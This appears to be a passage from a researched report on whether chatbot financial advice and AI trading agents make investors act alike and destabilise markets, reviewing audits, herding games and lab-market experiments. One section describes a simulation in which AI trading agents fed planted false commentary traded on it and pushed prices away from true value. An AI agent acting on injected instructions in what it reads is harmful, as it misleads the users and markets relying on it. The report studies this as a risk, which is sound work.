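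It is harder to dispute that one answer dominates. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers about time compared it to a river. The rest contained dozens of other ideas, and changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. If stock tips follow this pattern, a few famous companies would make up most answers to plain questions, while more specific questions would spread demand across more companies.

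### Ten traders worth 1.4

Users of the same chatbot consult copies of one model, which should agree more than different models do. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) simulated a prediction market, in which traders bet on the answer to a question and the price shows the group's estimate. All ten traders were copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, which made the ten equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy working alone (70.2%), and using 40 copies didn't help.

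When Begin and colleagues compared models from four different families, the correlation fell to 0.40. At that level, ten traders would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The questions had known answers and were chosen because they invite common misconceptions, so the models may have looked more alike than they would on ordinary questions.

### What makes the models alike

The most obvious reason different models might make the same mistakes is shared training data, since developers all draw on much of the same public internet. Bommasani and colleagues' experiment supports this, but it used models far simpler than a chatbot. They also tested whether building on the same large pre-trained model has a similar effect, and got mixed results. Image models trained from scratch on one small image collection had more failures in common than models built on a shared base. Bommasani and colleagues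 suspect that the base model's much broader training kept the models built on it from picking up the small collection's quirks.

Tuning to human preferences, in which developers train a model towards the kinds of answers people like, may also lead models to make the same mistakes. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same model before and after this step. The error correlation between copies of the model rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. This is good evidence that tuning makes a model repeat its own mistakes, but much weaker evidence that it makes rival companies' models converge.

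Models may also become more similar because they are trained on text that other models wrote. Jiang and colleagues suggested this but did not test it, and outsiders would struggle to test it because companies keep their training data private.

Finally, better models may be converging on correct answers, which would be harmless and would explain much of their overall agreement. This can't by itself explain why they choose the same wrong answers, although tempting wrong answers to hard questions might. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a high correlation among leading models but didn't identify its cause, so it is still unclear whether better models share a flaw or the questions they still get wrong are just the hard ones.

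### When nobody knows the answer yet

Valuing a company is more like making a rough estimate than answering a multiple-choice question. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on estimates of unknown quantities. A model's repeated answers varied independently around its typical answer, so averaging them removed this variation. But different models' typical answers tended to be wrong in the same direction. Their errors had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with less weight on extreme cases.

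Shared mistakes about the future are hard to measure because there is no true value to look up yet. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions about world events from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models together equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

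Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus what happened, so it includes chance. If two people both give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their errors are identical on every toss, although neither has made a mistake. The correlation of 0.96 that Zhang found among three models' stock calls has a similar weakness, because models that nearly always recommend buying are right and wrong about the same stocks.

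Some of the error in Spiro's test came from a real bias shared by all three models, which overestimated the chance of a yes answer by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Human forecasters on the site were much more accurate, though they could follow the news while the models saw only the question and some background.

*TimeSeek* (2026) found that the size of models' errors on prediction market questions had a correlation of only 0.19 to 0.41 with the size of the market's errors. Models therefore make some mistakes that the market doesn't, and people who trade on the models' forecasts could bring those mistakes into the price.

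Spiro also looked for evidence of the second link, uptake, by checking whether people had absorbed the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch, human forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but no more than their movement towards the truth could explain. The sample was too small to rule out a modest influence, and practised forecasters are probably less likely than most people to defer to a chatbot.

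These correlations can't be applied directly to stock tips, but they give a rough idea of how much using different models might help. Suppose buy-or-sell answers were as correlated as the errors in Begin and colleagues' tests, and users followed them 12% of the time. Two users' orders would then have a correlation of about 0.010 if they used the same model and 0.006 if they used different ones. In the earlier example of a million $500 orders in one share, the typical net flow would be about $50 million if everyone used the same model, and still about $38 million if every user had a different one.

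Differences between users could help as much. When Begin and colleagues gave the ten copies of Llama different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, the correlation between their errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44. Real investors also differ in their savings, their plans and how they word their questions, so the answers they get should vary more than those of ten copies given the same prompt.

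## Audits of the investment advice that chatbots give

Several research teams have asked chatbots investors' questions and compared the answers. The models tend to pick large, famous companies, mostly in technology, when asked for shares that will beat the market. For questions about how to invest savings, they mostly recommend broad funds and vary the amount with the user's risk tolerance. Nobody in these audits has to act on the answers, so the audits test only whether the advice is similar, which is the first of the four links.

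### Shares to beat the market

*AI Managed Household Portfolios* (Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan, 2026) uses stock recommendations collected daily from chatbots, starting in August 2025. Asking chatbots about the future avoids a common flaw in tests on old data, where a model's training data may already show which shares went up.

*AI managed household portfolios*, as summarized by the research library Altiorem, tested ChatGPT 5.0 and 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. In some prompts, the researchers asked for a portfolio that would beat a market index over a year. In others, they asked the model to manage an existing portfolio. ChatGPT 5.0 recommended about 20 stocks, while Gemini recommended a median of 4.5. Semiconductor companies made up 40.9% of the AI portfolios on average. The portfolios had an average beta of 1.6, meaning they tended to move 1.6% when the market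 moved 1%. When the researchers asked for a beta between 0.9 and 1.1, the models stayed near the top of that range.

Portfolios managed by ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini became more concentrated over time and left out many sectors, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks, research finds* (2026). ChatGPT put 18% to 20% of the money it managed into Nvidia.

Carlin and colleagues identify media attention as the main driver of the picks. The recommended companies had an average of 156,800 news articles each, compared with 16,500 for the average company in the database. They were also about fifteen times as large by market value, and large companies get more coverage. Regressions linked the picks to attention too, but fame, size and past success are hard to separate without an experiment that changes one of them. All three are public and the same for every model,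 so any of them could explain why rival companies' chatbots make similar picks.

The models' picks beat the S&P 500 by 1.7 percentage points over six months. But when Carlin and colleagues compared each stock with others of similar size, valuation and past performance, the advantage shrank to 0.6 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The models had mostly chosen a type of stock that was doing well. If the picks contain no information that the market lacks, buying them does not bring prices closer to what the stocks are worth.

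Older models favoured similar stocks. In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 16,200 prompts that varied the budget, time horizon, risk tolerance and other details. Apple and Microsoft were favourites across the models, and prompts designed to remove the bias did not eliminate it. The Gini index averaged 0.95, on a scale from 0, when every stock gets the same amount of money, to close to 1, when one stock gets nearly all of it.

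That Gini index is less alarming than it looks, because a portfolio that copied the whole market would also have a high one, as a few companies account for much of the market's value. The index also rises if a model mentions many obscure stocks once each. When the questions varied, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named 2,961 different stocks and Gemini 1.5 Flash only 278, so some models spread at least part of their advice very widely.

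Models may also favor recent winners because they predict that trends will continue. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) had models forecast short-term returns from past ones. The forecasts were too optimistic overall and extended recent trends too far, even though individual stocks tend to reverse over short periods. People who acted on such forecasts would be following trends, which enlarges price swings.

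Some of the tilt may be towards AI itself. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models without web access for ranked lists of five recommendations. AI appeared in 41% of the investment lists. The right percentage is unknown, so this could be good advice. Their salary test is better evidence of a shared mistake. Replacing an ordinary job title with an AI-related one raised the models' salary estimates by about 10%, though the AI jobs paid only 2.7% more than closely matched non-AI jobs. All 11 models overestimated AI salaries by more than other salaries. If they overvalue AI companies in the same way, their errors will not cancel out, but the study did not test share valuations.

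### Three models that almost always say buy

Zhang found the most extreme agreement among chatbots, after asking Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek for daily calls on 24 large US stocks, mostly in technology, from February to November 2026. When all three made a call on the same stock, they unanimously recommended buying in 97.0% of cases in calm markets and 95.6% after a month in which the Nasdaq-100 index had fallen.

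Zhang's error correlation of 0.96 adds very little to this, because models that make the same calls also make the same errors, even if one reasoned carefully and another guessed.

Cohen's kappa is a better measure because it accounts for how often the models recommend Buy. Two models that each recommended Buy at random 97% of the time would agree about 94% of the time. Kappa is 0 for agreement at that chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, and Zhang's models averaged 0.64. They therefore agreed more than their high rate of Buy recommendations alone would produce, but the estimate depends on a few cases. Of the 161 joint calls that Zhang could score and classify by market conditions, 155 were unanimous Buys, three were unanimous Sells and three were split.

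The near-unanimity is puzzling at first, because DeepSeek often said Sell:

| Model | Buys | Sells | Sells as a share of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1,089 | 20 | 1.8% |
| Gemini | 627 | 58 | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek | 541 | 205 | 27.5% |

This happens because Zhang does not count a Hold as a call. Suppose all three models give a Buy on four days, and on another four DeepSeek gives a Sell while the others give a Hold. The models disagree on half the days, but the comparison includes only the first four, so the measured agreement is 100%. Zhang's data show a similar pattern. DeepSeek gave roughly 136 Sells in the period that Zhang scored by market conditions, and at most six fell on days when both other models also made a call.

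Joint calls were also rare. The 161 cases come from 3,398 combinations of a stock and a day, so the 97% figure covers less than 5% of the occasions on which a user might have asked. On most of the other occasions, at least two of the models gave neither a Buy nor a Sell.

However, the overlap in when the models made calls is better evidence of similarity than their unanimity. Claude made a call on about 26% of the 3,398 occasions, Gemini on 16% and DeepSeek on 18%. If they had chosen their occasions independently, all three would have made a call on the same occasion about 25 times, but they did so 161 times. The models evidently tend to make calls on the same stocks on the same days. News could explain this, and so could a few stocks that all three always recommended.

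Holds also don't cancel Buys. If Claude's users buy a stock and DeepSeek's users do nothing, there are still more buyers than sellers. The three models together gave 2,257 Buys and 283 Sells. If every call led to an order of the same size, the order imbalance would be 0.78 on the scale from −1 to +1. That is a rough upper bound, since few people buy the same stock every day. Zhang also chose the stocks, added some during the year, and picked large companies of a kind that human analysts rarely tell people to sell.

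The models differed most when prices fell. The share of DeepSeek's recommendations that were Buys dropped sharply in the last months of the sample, when Nvidia lost 47% in about six weeks, while Claude's stayed high in every month. Users following Claude's advice would have been buying from users following DeepSeek's, so a mixture of models could soften a crash even if the same models agree in calm markets. But one sell-off is too little evidence to establish a pattern.

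### Agreement on names and disagreement on trades

Other tests found less agreement. *Claude, make me rich*, a column on Bloomberg's coverage of the Alpha Arena tournament, describes models that traded US technology stocks for two weeks. The models made "wildly different decisions when given identical instructions", and more than four-fifths of the portfolios lost money.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Carlin and colleagues. Two models can both recommend Nvidia, but one may buy on Monday and sell on Wednesday while the other waits. A trader also has to decide when and how much to trade, and models can differ on either decision. Audits that compare only which stocks are recommended may therefore overstate how similar the resulting orders would be.

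*AI and Financial Fragility* (McClellan, 2025) compared price predictions from eight models developed in the United States, Europe and China. The predictions were positively correlated, especially over short periods. McClellan did not measure accuracy, so the models may have agreed because they were right. Short-term forecasts should also resemble each other because tomorrow's price is usually close to today's.

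### Advice about savings

In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) had 1,000 US adults write their own prompts describing their finances and asking for advice on spending and investing. GPT-5.2 answered, and a second model turned each answer into dollar amounts. The researchers then simulated people who followed the advice every year from age 22.

GPT-5.2 recommended holding an average of about 65% of the portfolio in shares, and the percentage declined after about age 45. Nearly all of the money in shares was in diversified funds. Individual shares, cryptocurrency, gold and collectibles together made up about 1% of the portfolios. The advice was close to the main principles of life-cycle theory, the standard economic account of how people should save and invest as they age. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar advice.

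Much of the difference between Carlin's results and those of Choukhmane and colleagues comes from the questions the chatbots were asked. An index fund can't beat its own index, so a model asked to beat the index has to choose particular stocks, and famous companies are an obvious choice. Choukhmane's participants were told to ask how to divide their savings between stocks and safer options. Broad funds are a natural answer to that question, and the participants rarely named a specific investment.

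Similar stock picks and similar savings advice have very different effects on the market. Suppose a million people invest $500 each. If they all copy ChatGPT 5.0's stock portfolio, about $95 million goes into Nvidia. If they all follow the savings advice, only about $5 million goes into individual shares, cryptocurrency, gold and collectibles combined. The rest goes into cash, bonds and funds that hold hundreds or thousands of companies.

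Under the square-root rule, even the $95 million would move the price of a very liquid stock, one that trades $30 billion a day, by only about 0.11%, assuming daily volatility of 2%. In the earlier example, $5 million moved a small company's share price by 1.3%. Media attention leads chatbots to the same companies, but those are usually the ones whose shares can absorb many orders with the least change in price. The danger is greater when a small company suddenly becomes famous.

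A crowd in index funds can push all share prices up or down together, rather than making one company expensive compared with its rivals. That adds to systematic risk, which is price movement shared by many assets that an investor can't remove by spreading money across more of them. Moving the whole market would take far more money than moving one company's share price, but arbitrageurs would also find the error harder to correct.

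There is some sign that chatbot advice pushes investors in the same direction, toward owning more shares. The participants in Choukhmane's survey held about 30% of their wealth in shares, and following a single round of advice would have raised this by about 5 percentage points. If many households followed such advice in the same year, they would be net buyers of shares. Long-term savers may well be right to own more shares, though.

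### How personal the advice is

Different users should get different advice, which is the main counterweight to having so few models. In Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues' *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice* (2025), 32 models recommended portfolios for 64 investor profiles. The models generally adjusted risk to the investor, and larger models did so more than smaller ones. Some results were consistent with home bias, a preference for companies in the investor's own country. Home bias would divide a worldwide herd of investors into national ones, which is more reassuring in large markets than in a country with only a few large listed companies.

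Chatbots can tailor investment advice using only a few of a client's details. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) gave four GPT models 1,000 invented clients and a menu of 20 investment products. They then trained simpler statistical models to predict the advice from each client's details. For most of the GPT models, the client's stated risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, while income hardly mattered. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, used a wider range of details.

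Ross and Lo also scored how similar each pair of clients' portfolios was by dividing what the two had in common by everything in either of them. The average score for GPT-5.4 was 0.36, which means that two randomly chosen clients had roughly 53% of their money in the same products. The short menu of products makes some overlap inevitable, and the invented clients were more varied than a real chatbot's users might be.

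Newer models' advice also depends heavily on how the investor answers a question about financial risk. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used 800 real US households that had answered the same risk question in 2007 and 2009. They gave seven current models each household's details twice, once with each year's answer, and kept everything else the same. When the two answers differed, the recommended share of stocks changed by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model.

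Each step on the four-level risk scale changed the advice by 20 to 28 points. In the households' actual portfolios, a one-level difference was associated with a difference of only about 10 points. Chatbot advice may therefore make the portfolios of cautious and bold investors less alike. But the models convert risk answers into portfolios in similar ways, so two people who give the same answer will get similar advice even if one uses Grok and the other uses Mistral.

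Because of this reliance on one answer, a crash that makes millions of people more cautious at once might lead all the models to recommend holding fewer shares. But the households' answers suggest that the shift may be small. Although 41% of people changed their answer between 2007 and 2009, a period that included the financial crisis, many of the changes offset each other and the average moved by only 0.11 of a level. Given how the models usually respond, that would change the average recommended stock share by 2 to 3 percentage points. Answers could shift much more in the worst week of a crash than they did over those two years.

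Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recommended about 2 percentage points less in shares when users mentioned the wider economy, usually because they were worried about inflation or a recession. Normally only some users raise such worries, but a frightening headline could lead many users to raise them on the same day.

### Asking the same model twice

The advice is fairly repeatable when the question is clear. Bakshi and colleagues sent the same prompt twice and found that the recommended stock share differed by an average of 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Choukhmane and colleagues repeated each of their users' prompts five times and found a median standard deviation of 6.5 points. Little of that variation came from converting the written answers into numbers. Their users wrote short, vague prompts and GPT-5.2 answered in prose, which left more room for variation than a request for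 a single percentage.

*Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) gave GPT, Gemini and Llama a questionnaire about their own attitude to risk. Only Gemini answered consistently across 100 attempts. The models' average answers mostly differed, but nearly all the answers described a long-term investor, and most fell into the moderate or moderately aggressive range.

Random variation of this kind matters to a single user but does little to protect the market, because it averages out across many users and leaves the model's typical answer. Variation helps more with stock picks, because if one user gets Nvidia and another gets a less famous company, their money goes to different companies.

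The wording of a request matters less than its content. Carlin and colleagues found in preliminary tests that changes in language or tone did not affect the stock picks. In Choukhmane's study, the content of people's prompts did affect the advice, but it added only a little variety. The recommended share in stock funds differed between men and women by 1.5 percentage points in a single round of advice. About two-thirds of that gap came from differences in their prompts, and the other third came from adding "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to the same text.

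### When the model searches the web

Ross and Lo found that web search made portfolios better diversified but different clients' portfolios more alike for three of their four models, even though the internet contains far more opinions than a short chatbot answer. GPT-5.4's overlap score rose from 0.36 to about 0.43, so two random clients would have had roughly 60% of their money in the same products instead of 53%. Ross and Lo suggest that the searches led the models towards a common set of current products.

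The result makes sense if the searches return the same popular pages for everyone. Each user would then get a wider range of investments, but all users would get the same ones. GPT-4o was the exception, with almost no change in overlap.

Search can also affect how quickly chatbots' advice changes. A morning news story can influence answers that afternoon, whereas without search a model's knowledge changes only when the company updates the model, so old advice can spread slowly over months. If chatbots favour companies in the news, as Carlin and colleagues found, search could turn a burst of coverage into a burst of similar recommendations. None of these audits measured how quickly the advice changes after a story appears.

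In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity for ten months at the CNMV, Spain's securities regulator. The chatbots scored all 35 companies in Spain's main share index on the first trading day of each month. Some scores relied on outdated or invented figures, even though the models could search for live data. An outdated figure on a popular website could give every user the same wrong answer, whereas invented figures will probably differ between conversations.

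Giving the models official company filings made their forecasts more accurate. If all chatbots used the same filings, their advice would probably become more alike, but the similarity would come from better information. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk also kept the models from rating every stock a Buy by asking for a score for every company and treating the five lowest as stocks to bet against. A chatbot asked to rank ten stocks has to put some at the bottom, but one asked only whether to buy Nvidia may just say yes.

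### From a recommendation to an order

Even if chatbots recommended similar portfolios and every user followed the advice exactly, their orders would not always be similar. For example, a user who already owns the recommended fund has nothing to buy, while one who invests part of each month's salary places small orders on payday, regardless of what the market has done.

Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's savings advice mostly told people where to put new savings and rarely told them to rebalance, which means selling some of what has risen and buying what has fallen. The advice would therefore produce few orders after a price movement, and the stock share of a portfolio drifted almost one-for-one with the market. A more detailed prompt written by the researchers did not change this pattern. An older study of household portfolios that they cite suggests that people offset about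 half of the drift in their stock share. Rebalancing trades dampen price swings, and the market would lose some of them if savers replaced their own habits with this advice.

The actively managed portfolios in Carlin's audit had average turnover of about 3% a day for ChatGPT 5.0 and 9% for Claude. Users who let a chatbot manage their shares this way would trade frequently, and if their chatbots reacted alike to the morning's news, they could all trade on it the same day. Savers who ask a chatbot once a year how much to put in an index fund could all get the same advice and still trade on different days.

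The balance between these two groups matters more than the average similarity of the answers, but audits can't measure it because the researchers choose the questions. In Choukhmane's survey, 48% of participants had used AI for financial information or advice in the previous three months. Saving and investing were each raised by 49% of those users, but "investing" could include both choosing a pension fund and asking which stock will be the next Nvidia.

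## Experiments and simulations with AI traders

Researchers have built small artificial markets where AI models trade, to find out what happens when similar advice turns into orders. They set the true value of each share, so they can tell whether a price move is justified. These experiments test two of the four links: whether AI traders behave alike, and whether their orders move prices away from true value. They can't test whether people follow advice or act at the same time, because the AI agents carry out their own decisions and the rules determine when everyone trades.

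### A game about copying

Hansen and Lee (2026), two economists at the Federal Reserve, tested whether AI traders copy what others do. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, they repeated a 2009 experiment in which Cipriani and Guarino had 32 finance professionals in London play a trading game. Hansen and Lee had four AI models play instead: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro.

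In the game, a share is worth either 0 or 100, with equal odds, and its price starts at 50. Eight traders each trade once, in random order. Before trading, each gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time. A white signal suggests that the share is worth 100, and a blue one that it is worth 0. The traders can also see the price and all earlier trades. In every round they state what they would do with each signal, which shows whether the signal affects their choice.

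If the first trader gets a white signal, the share has a 70% chance of being worth 100, so its expected value is 70 and the trader buys at 50. The market maker, a computer program, infers that the buyer had a white signal and raises the price to 70. If the second trader also gets a white signal, the expected value rises to 84, so the trader should buy at 70. If the second trader gets a blue signal, the two signals cancel out and the expected value returns to 50, so the trader should sell. Traders in this version should always follow their own signals, because the price already reflects everything that earlier trades revealed.

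Copying can be profitable in another version of the game, where the market maker believes there is only a 15% chance that the share's value has changed from 50. It therefore raises the price slowly, to only 58 after two purchases. But a trader who gets a signal knows that the value has changed, and that the two buyers probably had white signals. Even with a blue signal, this trader should value the share at about 69 and buy.

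| Version | Decision | Professionals | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying never pays | Follow own signal | 46% | 61% |
| Copying never pays | Same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% |
| Copying can pay | Follow own signal | 51% | 97% |
| Copying can pay | Same trade whatever the signal | 12% | 0% |

The AI agents followed their own signals more often than the professionals did, and none of them followed the crowd against their own signal. When they made the same trade regardless of their signal, they always traded against the crowd.

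However, the agents avoided herding partly because they mistakenly ignored the earlier trades. In most of their written explanations, they valued the share at 70 after a white signal and 30 after a blue one, regardless of what others had done. In one round of the version where copying can be profitable, other traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 planned to sell if it got a blue signal because it valued the share at 30, when the correct value was 83.

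After Hansen and Lee told the agents when copying was profitable, the agents followed the crowd much more often, in 47% of decisions, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. A company that tunes a trading agent for profit might get a similar change. In simulations of 100 rounds, prices usually reached the true value faster with these agents than with the others, but a few wrong early signals sometimes started a cascade that left the price nearly 100 units from the true value.

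In the version where copying is never profitable, two of the four models followed both signals less often than the professionals did (37% for Claude 3.5 and 38% for Nova Pro), usually because they traded on only one of them. Hansen and Lee estimate that the professionals followed the crowd against their own signals in only about 5% to 6% of decisions, so there was little herding for AI to remove.

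### Following the same signal

In this game, a computer draws each trader's signal separately, so traders who follow their own signals will often disagree. If a chatbot's users ask it whether a piece of news is good or bad for a company, its answer is their signal, and they may all get the same one.

Eight separate signals are all wrong about once in 15,000 games, while a single shared signal is wrong 30% of the time. When the shared signal is wrong, even traders who never copy anyone would all make the same bad trade. Hansen and Lee also note that using AI to interpret information could make traders' signals more alike and increase correlation, even if AI reduces copying.

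In a version of the experiment where the colours were changed so that red meant good news and green meant bad news, Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong, buying on bad signals and selling on good ones. Claude 3.7 did about as well as it had with the original colours. A market full of Claude 3.5 agents would have moved in the wrong direction because the agents shared the same mistake, even if none of them copied the others.

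The colour test is artificial, but real news can also mean the opposite of what it usually does. For example, strong employment figures can lower share prices if they make an interest rate rise more likely. If a popular model misread such news, its users could all make the same mistake at the same time.

### Better models and more similar orders

Ross and colleagues measured how similar seven models' orders are by giving them the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between price and value, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' opinions. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario, then used a regression to remove the part of the order that responded to the price gap. For each of the 21 pairs of models, they calculated the correlation between the remaining parts of their orders.

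The correlation was higher between more capable models. Together, a pair's average score on MMLU-Pro (a test of knowledge and reasoning) and whether the same company made both models explained 58% of the variation in correlation between pairs. Capability accounted for nearly all of that, and sharing a maker had no clear effect. Ross and colleagues' estimates imply an average correlation of about 0.48. By the effective-number formula, even a very large number of such models would be equivalent to only about two independent ones.

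The evidence that correlation rises with capability is weaker than the reported significance levels suggest. The regression treats the 21 pairs as independent, but they come from only seven models. Each model is in six pairs, so one unusual model can affect more than a quarter of the data. It is also unclear which models count as capable. GPT-5.4 nano is second from the bottom of the paper's list on MMLU-Pro, but third from the top in a ranking based on people's preferences between answers.

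Averaging five answers also makes the models look more alike than they would to users who ask once, because it removes much of the randomness in each model's answers.

The biggest problem is that the regression removes only the response to the price gap. When analysts are very enthusiastic about a company in one scenario, buying a little more may be sensible, but the extra purchases remain in the data as similar behaviour that the price gap doesn't explain. A weak model that ignores the analysts will then seem more independent than good models that take them into account. The rising correlation could mean that better models share more mistakes, or that they understand the scenarios better. Also removing the responses to trends, volatility and analysts' opinions would help to separate these explanations.

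### When the crowd reads the same false story

Ross and colleagues also simulated markets in which AI agents traded a share with noise traders, who bought and sold at random. The share was worth 100 at first, rose to 120 in round 33 and fell to 90 in round 66. Each market used agents based on a single model: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a small version of Gemini. The researchers measured the tracking error, the average distance between the share's price and its value.

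With all three models, the tracking error fell steadily as AI agents replaced noise traders. When only AI agents were left, it was about 1.3 with Gemini, 1.7 with Haiku and 2.1 with Sonnet. Sonnet was the most capable of the three, but corrected prices least because it placed smaller orders in response to the same mispricing.

Similar trading was useful here because the agents were right. But in every round they received a slightly noisy estimate of the share's true value and only had to compare it with the price, while real investors have to work out the value themselves.

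The result reversed when all the agents read the same false commentary. In each round they saw eight comments, all with the false claim that the value estimate was 25% to 30% too high and the advice to trade on a lower figure. The more AI agents there were, the less accurate the price became. With AI agents alone, the tracking error was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders moved the price towards the true value, compared with 100% when the comments were ordinary market remarks that conflicted with one another.

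This shows that a common source can turn traders who stabilise a market into traders who destabilise it. The size of the effect is much less informative. Noise traders don't read commentary, so it couldn't mislead them, and the study didn't include a comparison with people who read the same comments. The comments also came close to instructing traders to misprice the share. Real market commentary is rarely so unanimous, and some professional investors would bet against it. Ross and colleagues ran each of these markets only three times, and each market without injected comments five times.

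Their model of the correlation suggests that using different AI models would help only partly. It divides the variance of the unexplained part of an order into a part shared by users of the same model family, a part shared by everyone who sees the same information, and a personal part:

correlation within a family = (family part + information part) / total

correlation between families = information part / total

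If the three parts are equal, two agents from the same family have a correlation of 0.67, and two from different families have a correlation of 0.33. Using models from different families removes the family part, but the agents can still make the same mistake if every chatbot finds the same false story on the web. Ross and colleagues did not test this prediction, because each simulated market contained only one model family.

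### Markets with a known value

Laboratory markets are a stricter test of whether AI traders create bubbles, since people often create bubbles there even when they can calculate a share's value. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) compared markets with 20 copies of the same model to 19 markets of human traders.

Each trader started with 100 units of cash and four shares. Cash earned 5% interest per period, while each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, or 0.7 on average. After 30 periods, the experiment bought back every share for 14. The share was therefore worth 14 throughout:

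value = average dividend / interest rate = 0.7 / 0.05 = 14

In each period, the traders submitted orders and a computer chose the price at which the most shares could change hands.

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, used nearly the same design with 14 models and 20 periods. Both papers report the mean squared difference between price and value, and its square root gives a typical pricing error:

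| Traders | Experiment | Typical error on a share worth 14 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | Ouyang and Sui | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ouyang and Sui | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Ouyang and Sui | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Henning and colleagues | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | Henning and colleagues | 0.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | Henning and colleagues | 5.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Ouyang and Sui | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | Ouyang and Sui | 10.3 |
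| Llama 3.1 70B | Ouyang and Sui | 10.7 |
| People | Henning and colleagues | 20.7 |

How close AI traders keep prices to value depends heavily on the model. Henning and colleagues conclude that AI traders generally keep prices near value, which fairly describes their best models, and even GPT-3.5 did much better than people. In Ouyang and Sui's test, the typical error was three-quarters of the share's value with Llama 3.1 70B, but almost zero with Llama 3.3 70B, the next version tested.

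AI traders can also misprice shares together in a calm market. In Henning and colleagues' markets, copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro let the price fall well below the shares' fundamental value of 14 and were slow to buy. The AI traders also used less varied strategies than people did. This did little harm when the common strategy was to buy below 14 and sell above it, but when the common strategy was wrong, few traders were left to counteract it.

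### Familiar biases and faster action

Ouyang and Sui found that AI traders had two tendencies common among human investors. They tended to sell shares that had gained value and keep those that had lost it, which is known as the disposition effect, and they expected recent price movements to continue. After a 10% rise in the latest period, their forecasts for the return over the next ten periods were about 6 percentage points higher. The share had a constant value of 14, so the rise gave them little reason to expect further gains.

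Selling assets that have gained value works against a price rise, while expecting the rise to continue adds to it. In these markets, the average price still rose above 14 in the early rounds and later fell back.

When the price was above 14, the agents more often wrote that the share was overpriced and that they hoped to sell it at a higher price. In those cases, explaining the true value would not necessarily have stopped the bubble. However, Ouyang and Sui counted any price above 14 as a bubble, so their comparison includes slight as well as severe overpricing.

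The agents also acted on their forecasts more consistently than people usually do. A human investor may expect shares to rise but never get round to buying any. Trading agents like Robinhood's remove much of this inertia.

### When different models meet

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, used a market in which agents forecast prices instead of placing orders. Six agents made forecasts for 50 periods, and a formula turned their forecasts of the next price into the current one:

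price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

Here 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is also the share's true value. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is 98, so even a bad forecast looks almost right if everyone shares it.

Five of the 15 models tested created bubbles, in which the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods in a row. Three others, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, kept the price at or very near 60. The remaining seven avoided bubbles but made other errors. Human participants in the original experiment created bubbles in five of six markets.

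Models of middling ability were the most likely to create bubbles. Weaker models didn't extend price trends aggressively enough, while the strongest calculated the true value and stuck to it. Qwen3-14B created a bubble in every run with its reasoning mode on and in none with it off. Copies of the strongest models agreed closely with each other, but on the right price. These results suggest that more capable models don't necessarily make markets riskier.

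A market with six different models was much less predictable. Saxena and colleagues ran the same mixture 50 times, and bubbles formed in about half of the runs, although only two of the six models created bubbles on their own. In 12% of runs, the market was fairly calm for the first 25 periods but became volatile later. A short period of stability is therefore weak evidence that a mixture of AI traders is safe.

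The bubbles grew because the better models changed their forecasts. If GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash had kept forecasting 60, the price could not have passed about 660, but it rose well above that. In another test, the researchers put each of these models in its own market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both forecast 60 at first, then began to follow the trend when the price turned out to be different.

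GPT-5 Mini mixed cautious forecasts with the trend and dampened the swings. Gemini 3 Flash tried to predict the other agents' forecasts. This made the bubbles sharper, but Gemini earned an average of 536 points per period, compared with 320 for GPT-5 Mini.

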